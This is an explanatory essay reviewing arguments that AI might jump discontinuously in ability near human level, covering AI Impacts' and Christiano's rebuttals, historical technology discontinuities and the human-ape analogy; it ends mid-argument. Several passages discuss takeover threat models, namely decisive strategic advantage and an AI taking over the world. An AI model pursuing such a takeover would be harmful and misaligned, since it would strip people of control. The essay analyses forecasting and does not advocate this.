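# Arguments that AI would jump in ability near human level, and how the rebuttals have held up

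## What counts as a discontinuity, and which arguments are at issue?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, although definitions vary. People who study AGI have long disagreed about how it would arrive. Some expect gradual progress, with each generation of systems somewhat more useful than the last, until the best match people at everything. Others expect a discontinuity, meaning a single advance that puts a measure of progress well above its past trend. On that view, the world may see years of AI with modest effects and then, quite suddenly, a system that can do almost anything.

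Two collections of the arguments for expecting a discontinuity around AGI appeared in February 2018, each with rebuttals. AI Impacts, a small research group around Katja Grace, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, and Paul Christiano, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Takeoff speeds*. Both found the arguments weak. They wrote before modern large language models existed, and the years since have produced evidence on many points that were then matters of intuition.

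### Origins of the debate

The idea of runaway improvement in machine intelligence goes back at least to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The passage gives no timetable, and because it starts from a machine already well beyond any human, it leaves open how suddenly that first machine would arrive.

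Much of the later argument took shape in late 2008, when Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, describe the main subject as the likelihood of a "hard takeoff", or "FOOM". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could make this transition very quickly and in one place. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements by many contributors, as it does in most of the economy. He accepted that machines could bring rapid change. One of his posts, collected in the debate e-book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, is titled "Emulations Go Foom" and is about software copies of human brains.

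Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much wider readership. By the middle of the decade, it was close to the standard assumption among people worried about AI risk that AGI would arrive suddenly. Ben Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, remembers a strong feeling among effective altruists concerned with the long-term future that AGI would probably emerge suddenly. Some wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning was worth starting, since it might be too late by graduation.

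Grace (2018) announced the AI Impacts list in *Will AI see sudden progress?* on 24 February, the day Christiano's essay came out. Grace was disappointed that years of debate had changed so few minds, and noted that much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations. A written summary would at least let people point to the step they disputed. Grace invited readers to send in missing arguments and acknowledged "probably missing things", since many people who had thought about the matter gave a sudden local takeoff substantial probability.

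### Why suddenness mattered

Whether AI would jump in ability mattered partly because it affected how much warning people would have. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a gradual path on which researchers can test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond, and bring governments on board before the most dangerous systems exist. On that path, nobody has to get every detail right in advance. On a sudden path, people would have little warning and would need to do most of the preparation before the jump.

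The other reason was that one party might come to dominate the world. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for this a "decisive strategic advantage". According to AI Impacts, such a lead arguably requires some large discontinuity, and so does a single "deployment" event on which everything depends. The likelihood of a discontinuity therefore affects how much effort to spend planning for either. Grace thought that a small group or an AI could also take over the world without a step change in anything, though this seemed less likely.

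A gradual path has its own difficulties. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the outcome would depend on the usual political and economic competition among many parties, and there would be plenty of chances to influence events but no central point from which to steer them.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For a measure that has been rising in a straight line, the calculation is a division:

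size in years = height of the jump above the trend ÷ average gain per year before it

The faster a field is already improving, the larger an advance has to be to count as a discontinuity. A chess program that appears 200 rating points above the trend is four years ahead if the best ratings had been rising by 50 points a year, and twenty years ahead if they had been rising by 10. For a measure that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses doublings instead of points. An eightfold jump is three doublings, which equals six years of progress if the measure doubles every two years, but only one year if it doubles every four months.

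AI Impacts illustrated discontinuity with chess ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. In its 2018 list, AI Impacts identified a discontinuity in these ratings in 2007, equal to a little over five years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) used the best program at the end of each year, assumed a linear trend, and instead found a discontinuity in 2008, equal to four years of progress.

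Better software caused only part of the jump. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that kept the same hardware also jumped around then, but by less. The size of a jump is therefore not enough to identify its cause. A figure such as "five years" is also an estimate that depends on how the analyst draws the earlier trend.

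AI Impacts does not count every sudden change as a discontinuity. It handles the first appearance of something separately. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, for example, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which on this measure is infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts also excludes measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, and convoluted measures designed to catch a jump. On natural measures that people want to improve, it reported that single advances worth more than about ten years of progress are rare. This is the base rate, meaning how often large discontinuities occur across technologies in general, before considering anything special about AI.

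### Suddenness, speed, lead and timing

Writers on takeoff have often used "fast", "hard" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. But whether progress breaks with its trend is a separate question from how long it takes, and neither determines whether one project gets far ahead of the others. It also matters whether a jump comes on the way to AGI or after AGI exists.

Older definitions were based on how long a takeoff lasts. *AI takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes a hard takeoff as one lasting "minutes, days, or months". But a short takeoff need not contain a discontinuity. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, measured takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. Davidson predicted that this would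 take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the face as a whole is very steep. Conversely, in a slow-moving field, a discontinuity worth fifteen years of progress may be quite small in absolute terms.

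The size of a lead over competitors depends on how steep the trend is, as well as on any discontinuity in it. Suppose two laboratories follow the same smooth curve six months apart. If AI capability on some measure doubles every two years, the leader is ahead by about 19%. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64, even though the curve has no discontinuity. Conversely, a discontinuity gives nobody a lasting advantage if every rival can copy the advance behind it within a week.

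The distinction between a jump to AGI and a jump from it comes from *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel 2020). Garfinkel calls the jump to AGI "sudden emergence", which Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines as AI systems being mostly inconsequential until extremely capable ones abruptly appear. Garfinkel calls the jump from AGI "explosive aftermath", which Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* defines as AI improving extremely rapidly to superintelligence after the first highly capable system arrives, however that system came about. People who speak of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which of the two they mean.

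Sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath can each happen without the other. AI could approach human level visibly over decades, then improve much faster once it takes over its own research. It could also reach human level by surprise and then improve at the pace of ordinary engineering. People would have little warning before AGI if it emerged suddenly, and little time to react afterwards if the aftermath were explosive. The boundary between the two is blurry, because AI might become good at AI research well before anyone would call it human-level in general.

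### Christiano's test: four years before one

Christiano is a gradualist, meaning he expects AI just short of AGI to be nearly as useful as AGI, so that progress is continuous even if very fast. His essay makes this view testable by predicting that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (reproduced in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He calls this a slow takeoff.

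The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the prediction would come true automatically, because any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling of output will normally show at least a doubling too.

At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it must grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one it must grow by 100%. Suppose growth is 15, 20, 25 and 30% in successive years, then 100% in the fifth. Output reaches 2.2 times its starting level in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. If growth is instead 3% for three years and 10% in the fourth, output rises by only a fifth before the year of 100% growth, and the takeoff is fast. Christiano describes the fast scenario as one where growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000%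 "without stopping at 30%/year".

The word "slow" can therefore mislead people into expecting a long, calm transition. Christiano thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to go from AI that brings perhaps 50% annual growth to AI that brings 100%. He also argued that AI would have a larger impact on the world, sooner, in a slow takeoff. If superintelligent AI arrives in 2040 in both scenarios, for example, 2037 looks much like any other year in the fast one, but in the slow one weaker AI has already transformed industry and military power by then. AI therefore has greater effects at every date before 2040 in the slow scenario.

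Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. The disagreement is partly about when superintelligence will arrive, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to be further in the future. The two descriptions are compatible because Christiano measures time back from superintelligence, while Yudkowsky measures it from today.

World output also depends on things other than AI capability, such as regulation and how quickly firms adopt new tools. Yudkowsky expected it to stay near its trend until the world ended abruptly. If the economic effects of AI arrive late and all at once, the change can count as "fast" under the test even though AI itself improved smoothly.

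### The arguments on the two lists

Christiano's positive case has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one would already transform the world almost as much. An argument for a jump has to contradict at least one of these premises. The first could fail if general intelligence depends on a single missing insight, because there may be no slightly worse version to build. The second would fail if nearly matching humans is worth little and surpassing them is worth a great deal, because the slightly worse version would change little.

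AI Impacts reached a similar position in a different way. It started with the low base rate and then looked for reasons to treat AGI as an exception. The eleven reasons it considered are below, with the conditions under which it would take each more seriously.

| Argument | The claim | What would make AI Impacts reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid variation | A small evolutionary distance separates humans from other apes, yet humans are vastly more successful; AI may leap in the same way. | Evidence that individual humans are radically superior on abilities evolution was plausibly selecting for, and that individual ability explains human success better than shared innovations do |
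| Brain scaling | If larger brains explain human ability, more hardware may yield disproportionately better AI. | The same evidence, along with figures relating human brain size to intelligence or to important skills |
| Intelligence explosion | AI that contributes to AI research makes each further step easier and faster. | Strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop; quantitative models of current relationships that suggest very fast growth |
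| One algorithm | Intelligence may rest on one simple idea, so that finding it brings enormous progress at once. | Strong reason to think intelligence an especially simple innovation, together with evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause discontinuities |
| Deployment scaling | After building one AGI, developers can make a huge number of copies with little extra effort. | Another large discontinuity, which copying could then amplify |
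| Train versus test | Finding and training an AGI takes far more computing power than running it, so the first success comes with hardware for vast numbers of copies. | The group named no condition, but thought it might have failed to understand a stronger form of the argument |
| Starting high | The first AGI may enter at a high level on some important measure where nothing had scored before. | An example of this without a jump in any broader measure; historical data showing that valuable technologies tend to start high; further reasons to expect it of AGI |
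| AlphaZero | DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned several board games with one system, may have been a discontinuity, which would make others likelier. | At least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure that had been a focus of earlier effort |
| Uneven skills | A system able to replace a human at every part of a task will be far better than human at some parts. | A trend of such jumps in other technologies, or reasons to expect them from AGI even though people can use partial automation first |
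| Payoff thresholds | Smooth technical progress may cross a line beyond which economic value or power leaps. | Frequent jumps in measures of value, though these would strengthen the argument only mildly |
| Human-competition threshold | In a world that humans dominate, going from slightly worse than humans to slightly better may multiply the value of AI. | Evidence that the human range is very narrow in some cognitive ability that matters everywhere |

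Christiano's essay covers several of the same arguments under other names. Its section on humans and chimps corresponds to "hominid variation", and its "secret sauce" argument is similar to "one algorithm". It treats the intelligence explosion as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does the next round. It also includes a version of "train versus test".

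Several of its arguments have no separate entry on the AI Impacts list. One concerns universality, the supposed ability of a mind to learn or work out anything given enough time, which humans perhaps have and chimpanzees lack. An AI that gained this ability might pass abruptly from limited to unlimited potential. A related suggestion is that an AI might suddenly go from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything, because every part of the world connects with every other.

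Other additions concern the use of AI more than its abilities. Organisations take a long time to put present-day AI to work, but a powerful AI might need hardly any time, so its effects could surge. Effects might also surge when the last human is removed from a process, if that person had been slowing down the rest of it. Christiano also considered whether AGI might arrive as a side effect of other work, with nobody trying to make it useful beforehand. That idea has had little support from either side. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, and Yudkowsky, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, expected it to come from a project explicitly trying to build it.

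The last argument in the essay's survey is that many individually weak arguments might add up to a strong one. Christiano did not think they did, because he considered each one perfectly consistent with continuous change.

### AI Impacts' conditions as a yardstick

AI Impacts wrote the conditions in the table in 2018, before most of the evidence existed, so readers can judge its rebuttals by a standard it chose in advance. Some conditions can be checked against data, at least in principle, such as whether recent AI progress contained a substantial discontinuity. Others require "strong reason" to believe something, and readers may disagree about whether a given argument is strong enough.

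If a condition were met, the argument would be open again, but that would not prove that AGI will bring a jump. Discussing AlphaZero, AI Impacts said that a substantial discontinuity in recent AI would raise its estimate of the chance of a jump by more than the change in the base rate alone, because it would suggest that the popular expectation of sudden progress was well founded, even if nobody had articulated the reasons. An unmet condition supports the rebuttal only to the extent that someone has checked whether it is met, and AI Impacts had not investigated the claims about AlphaZero when it published the list.

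Nearly all the conditions concern suddenness, so AI could have advanced very quickly since 2018 without meeting them. The exception is the intelligence explosion argument. AI Impacts acknowledged that a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It included the argument because, if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference between that and a discontinuity.

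## How often does technology make large sudden jumps?

Both lists of rebuttals rely on the claim that technologies rarely jump far ahead of their trends. The rarer such jumps are, the stronger the reason needed to expect one from AGI. In 2018 AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low", but it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress and had not finished looking. By April 2020 it had found many more.

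### Searching history for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. To find technologies that might have jumped, the group asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). It gathered around ninety suggestions this way and never finished examining about fifty of them. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, their sample probably contains more of them than technology in general, and they treat the frequency of jumps they found as a loose upper bound.

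For each area they chose a measure with usable records, such as the pounds of cotton one person can clean of seeds in a day, and plotted the best known performance at each date. They sized each jump in years of earlier progress, as with the chess ratings, but subtracted the years since the previous record. Suppose the record is 600 after rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention raises it to 800. The gain of 200 is worth 100 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the missed progress all at once doesn't count as having jumped.

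The group called a discontinuity "substantial" if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and "large" if it equaled at least a hundred. It added the label "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend. Many old records are sparse or erratic, so a new point can lie far from any line through them without being surprising.

### Ten large breaks with the past

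AI Impacts found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of the 38 trends. It counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, and traced all 88 to 63 separate events. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events and fell in 12 of the trends.

| Year | Advance | Measure that jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
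| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
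| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7, the first intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had made a large sudden jump. Penicillin produced no ten-year jump in reducing American deaths from syphilis, and the researchers found none in the energy of particle accelerators or the capacity of transatlantic cables.

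Whether this makes jumps rare depends on the measure. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which would give about a 2% chance of one in the twenty years before AGI. But such jumps also accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. The yearly figure is low partly because it includes long periods in which little happened. If AGI is far beyond the AI that precedes it, the 14% is arguably the better guide, because it measures how much of the progress came from jumps, however long that progress took. Both figures come from a sample chosen for its jumps, so both are probably too high for technology in general. Even so, "extremely low" now looks too strong. AI Impacts' post on the results, *Discontinuous progress in history*, acknowledges that large discontinuities were more common than expected, "though still not that common".

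The same post reports that the rate of progress had changed sharply at some point in fifteen of the trends, and that in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A jump may therefore signal faster progress to come, although the group described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

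### The atomic bomb, by weight and by price

People often cite nuclear weapons as the model of a sudden advance, and they fit by one measure engineers use to rate explosives, power per kilogram relative to TNT. Over a little more than a thousand years, this rating had risen from about 0.5 for gunpowder to about 2 for the best chemical explosive. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, rated around 4,500. If progress is exponential, the earlier rise was two doublings, each taking more than 500 years, and the bomb added eleven at once. These round numbers put the bomb about 6,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years from more exact data.

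AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were at first a cheaper way to blow things up. In 2014 dollars, one more bomb of this type cost about $335 million and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 per ton. Dividing the cost of the whole project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. In 1920, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. The comparison is rough and favors the older explosives, because their prices leave out the rest of the bomb.

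AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find, so progress there is more likely to be continuous. The wider investigation fits this idea. AI Impacts classed 16 of its measures as product features that are good to have but are not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 had 32 of the 39 large discontinuities. AI Impacts counted none in the six measures that came close to a product's main purpose. Two early cotton gins had seemed to jump ahead by more than a thousand years of progress, but the researchers thought missing records could easily explain this.

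Governments in 1945 cared about more than price per ton, however. A single aircraft could now destroy a city, which changed military power at once, whatever the bomb cost. A smooth cost curve would therefore do little to reassure someone worried about a sudden shift in power.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

A sample assembled by looking for jumps cannot show how common they are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably had no interest in jumps. Sempere judged each technology mostly from its Wikipedia article. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. Sempere rated 12 of the discontinuities as "big" (24% of the technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminium production.

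He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass the tests for a large, robust jump, which leaves four technologies in 50, or a little under 10%. Big jumps came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology and excluding printing, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year. Multiplying that by 10% gives 0.1% a year for technologies overall, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The match depends on his guess of one third, so it is less impressive than it looks.

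The 24% figure is a matter of judgement. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many, and that one of his cases, a new type of transistor, was worse than its rival in its first years. A researcher from AI Impacts commented that some of the categories are very broad. A field as wide as robotics may contain a jump somewhere even if nearly every technology within it improves smoothly. Sempere then sorted his list by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones.

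A technology is also much more likely to jump at some point in its history than at one particular point. AI has existed as a field since the 1950s, so a 24% chance of a big discontinuity somewhere in its history means a smaller chance of one at AGI. Sempere's own estimate for AI was higher than his base rate. He gave about a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, at perhaps 2% a year, but said he had not reached this estimate in a principled way.

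### Jumps that come and go with the measure

The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. Its speed in delivering a 140-character message was two thousand years ahead of the trend set by ships. But AI Impacts pointed out that a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads towards infinity at a finite date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

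Some jumps happened when smooth progress passed a threshold. The Wright Flyer flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed the fastest ocean liners did not average until 1909. But aircraft did not have the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, and by then they were so much faster that the first non-stop crossing averaged about four times the liners' record. People could have predicted this jump from the speed and range of aircraft, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings alone.

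A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* argued that anyone with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from can make a development look continuous, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere replied that he had not looked for variables that would make progress look smooth, and that if he had, his 24% figure would be too low. The commenter's point is still a reason not to be reassured by a smooth curve, since only people who are watching the curve and know what it means can take warning from it.

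### Measures that start from zero

Like the 2018 list, the investigation leaves out the first step of any measure from zero. Records of aircraft speed begin with the Wright brothers, so the Wright Flyer cannot appear in them as a discontinuity. The only discontinuity that AI Impacts found in those records up to 1976 is a 19-year jump by a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, in 1956. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) does allow for first steps, and has a column for whether the jump came at the start of the technology. One of his big cases is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, whose invention he regarded as the discontinuity.

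AI Impacts defends the exclusion rule by arguing that an important new technology should also cause a jump in some broader measure that already existed. Nuclear weapons, which did not exist before 1945, pass this test because they caused a jump in the existing record for explosives. The Wright Flyer fails it because trains already carried people faster. The rule is fair as long as somebody checks the broader measure, but AI Impacts conceded that it might not have looked properly at very broad ones.

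The rule now excludes little in the case of AGI. Researchers test AI on many tasks and businesses pay to use it, so AGI would be a new point on existing curves. The exception would be an important ability that nobody had measured before, as in the "starting high" argument.

### Small fields and crowded ones

Yudkowsky's favourite precedents are inventions whose closest predecessors were worth almost nothing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his argument that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging one that already worked. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining reaction did exist before the first one that achieved it, but only an hour before. If AGI is like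 this, Christiano is wrong to expect that a slightly worse AI would already transform the world.

Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer needed a lot of improvement before it mattered, and that by then aviation had become an industry. Few people had worked on powered flight, partly because the first solution was worth so little. Bitcoin fits this explanation too, because it had hardly any users in its first year and a tenth of its transactions would have been almost nothing. The atomic bomb, which Yudkowsky also cites, is harder to explain this way because it was very important from its first use.

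Christiano infers from this that progress is generally smoother in fields that attract more people and money. With many people searching, somebody finds each small improvement soon after it becomes possible. Individual surprises also tend to average out. If a year's progress is the sum of many independent contributions of similar size, its relative variation falls with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many contributions reduce the variation to a tenth. The calculation fails if a few contributions are vastly larger than the rest.

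Several of the ten large breaks fit the rule. The Great Eastern was an experiment that apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was a weapon of terror with a small shell and poor aim, and the transatlantic cable depended heavily on the persistence of one promoter, Cyrus Field. But AI Impacts listed how effort affects the smoothness of progress among its unanswered questions, so the historical support for the rule consists of examples.

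The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, which makes nuclear weapons look like the exception. But the money was spent late and all at once, and nobody had spent the previous decades making weaker versions. According to AI Impacts, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible a few years before the first bombs. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people discovered the possibility only after the bomb was already worth building.

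AI spending has less room for a surprise jump in 2026 than it did a few years ago. In 2021 Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research. He expected spending to grow enormously and progress to become less jumpy as it did. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing. In 2020 a commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the day. Today, spending would rise less than a thousandfold even if the world's entire economic output went into AI.

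The size of the industry is less protection against a surprise from new ideas. Money goes mainly to methods that already work, and a neglected method may have only a handful of people working on it, as powered flight did when balloons and airships were well established. Christiano replies that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a big field people notice it and invest before it overtakes the old one. He also accepts that a private project can work for a long time before announcing anything, so outsiders see a jump where its staff saw steady progress. Heavy investment can also make progress very fast while keeping it smooth.

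### Precedents or causes

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this trading of examples "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin and the atomic bomb, and Christiano responds with computers, ships and the Industrial Revolution. By 2013, Yudkowsky had concluded that the possible analogies contradict one another and that people should instead try to work out how AI itself will behave.

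Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, argued the point in 2021 with a thought experiment. Suppose someone in 1800 learns that entirely new physics will one day allow bombs that destroy cities. That person could learn almost nothing about how powerful such bombs could become from the history of ships and buildings, because that depends on the physics.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he would start with a base rate of about 5% and adjust it for what he learned about the technology. New physics would be a good reason to go higher, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, added that he did not see how "it depends on unknown facts" could justify odds above 5% for a sudden leap in AI without justifying the same odds for countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries.

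Shah's approach allows for Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning and shows how strong the evidence for a jump would need to be. If the chance of a jump starts at 2%, reaching even odds takes evidence about fifty times more likely in a world with a jump than in one without. If it starts at 14%, evidence six times more likely is enough. The historical record therefore affects how strong each argument about AGI needs to be, but doesn't settle whether any of them is strong enough. Bensinger thought one precedent was easily strong enough: general intelligence had already appeared once, in humans, who had used it to take over the world.

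## Does the rise of humans from apes suggest that AI will leap?

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly six to eight million years ago, a little over 1% of the time since the first vertebrates. Since then humans, but not chimpanzees, have acquired language, farming, science and spacecraft. The biological change looks small by comparison. According to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), a post on the blog Sandwalk, matching stretches of the two species' DNA are about 98.6% identical. That implies some 22 million mutations in each lineage since the split, and most new mutations have no effect on survival.

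Bensinger treats human evolution as a precedent. If modest changes to an ape's brain produced the dominant species on Earth, a modest change to an AI system might have a similarly disproportionate effect.

### Apes, brain size and von Neumann

AI Impacts states the argument cautiously, describing a jump in what intelligence achieves, "if not in intelligence itself". In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues more bluntly that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment, and that no chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

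Another version of the argument attributes the difference to brain size. A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed a method of counting neurons by dissolving brain tissue, puts the human total at about 86 billion and estimates about 28 billion for chimpanzees. She argues that the human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain. If a threefold increase in size accounts for most of the difference in achievement, giving an AI more hardware might produce a disproportionately large improvement.

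The last version of the argument compares people with one another. John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing, had a brain of roughly ordinary size. If small biological differences separate him from an average person, an AI might go from average ability to von Neumann's with little further work.

In response to the argument from brain size, AI Impacts argued that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will notice and buy more of it, so they will already be using enormous amounts by the time they reach any particular level of ability. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly. This argument has held up well. Developers found that larger models did better, and they increased their spending year after year.

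Progress can still be very fast on that path. Tripling a model's size and, as is common practice, its training data takes about nine times as much computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing by roughly four or five times a year. At that rate, models would triple in size, which is about the difference between a chimpanzee brain and a human one, in about a year and a half, with no break in the trend.

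Nobody knows whether brain size is the right guide to that distance. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* notes that the brains of more and less able people differ in size by well under a factor of ten, which suggests that AI would need only a small improvement to go from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it. But AI could already write better essays than some people when it was still far from doing most jobs. Weighing such evidence, Davidson estimated that closing the gap would take between ten and a billion times as much effective computing power, most likely about ten thousand times.

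### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano argues that for most of the history of apes, there was hardly any selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring if it finds food, avoids injury and handles its rivals well, and a talent for physics would add almost nothing. The two sets of skills overlap a little, which is the only reason evolution produced humans at all. A simple change to the brain might have greatly improved the technological and scientific abilities, but selection would hardly have favored it. Once circumstances changed and those abilities began to improve reproductive success, selection could pick up the simple changes quickly.

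Rohin Shah compared the rise of humans from apes to a physics student who eventually needs abstract algebra for work on general relativity. Years of physics make the algebra easy to pick up, so the student's ability in algebra leaps while their ability in physics rises steadily. The leap is real, but it comes from a change in what the student was studying. Someone who had studied algebra from the beginning would have improved at it more smoothly.

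Natural selection also has no foresight, and it acts mainly on individuals. Shared knowledge can make a group extremely powerful while doing little for the person who passes it on. In a discussion that followed the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Carl Shulman suggested that intelligence also benefits some species more than others. Among people, the reported correlation between IQ and job performance is 0.6 or higher for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual work. Shulman presumed that it is lower still for animals that lack useful hands or graze on low-density food.

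AI developers, in contrast, want useful systems all along. If a simple change would make a model much better at science, somebody has a reason to make it as soon as it is possible, so easy improvements shouldn't pile up unused for millions of years. AI Impacts inferred that someone who optimised for human-like success could build agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that would be "humanlike but somewhat worse".

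Christiano's account of evolution can weaken the argument from apes even if it is unproven. Suppose that a leap like the human one was certain if intelligence is inherently jumpy, and had a probability *p* of happening anyway, through changing selection, if intelligence is not. Seeing the leap then multiplies the odds that intelligence is jumpy by 1/*p*. Someone who initially gave jumpiness a 5% chance should move to a little under 10% if *p* is one half, and to about 34% if *p* is one tenth. So the human precedent is weak evidence if Christiano's account was fairly likely from the start, and quite strong evidence if it was unlikely. Neither side has offered a careful estimate of *p*.

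The rebuttal is weaker against arguments based on differences among people, because natural selection came closer to favouring technological talent in humans than in chimpanzees. Christiano accepted this when a commenter on his essay raised von Neumann. To roughly gauge the gap between von Neumann and an average person, Christiano looked up finishing times for a half-marathon, which had a standard deviation of a little over 10%. If von Neumann was four standard deviations above average, the gap is comparable to running about 50% faster. He then checked how long successive 50% improvements in the land speed record had taken, expecting long intervals.

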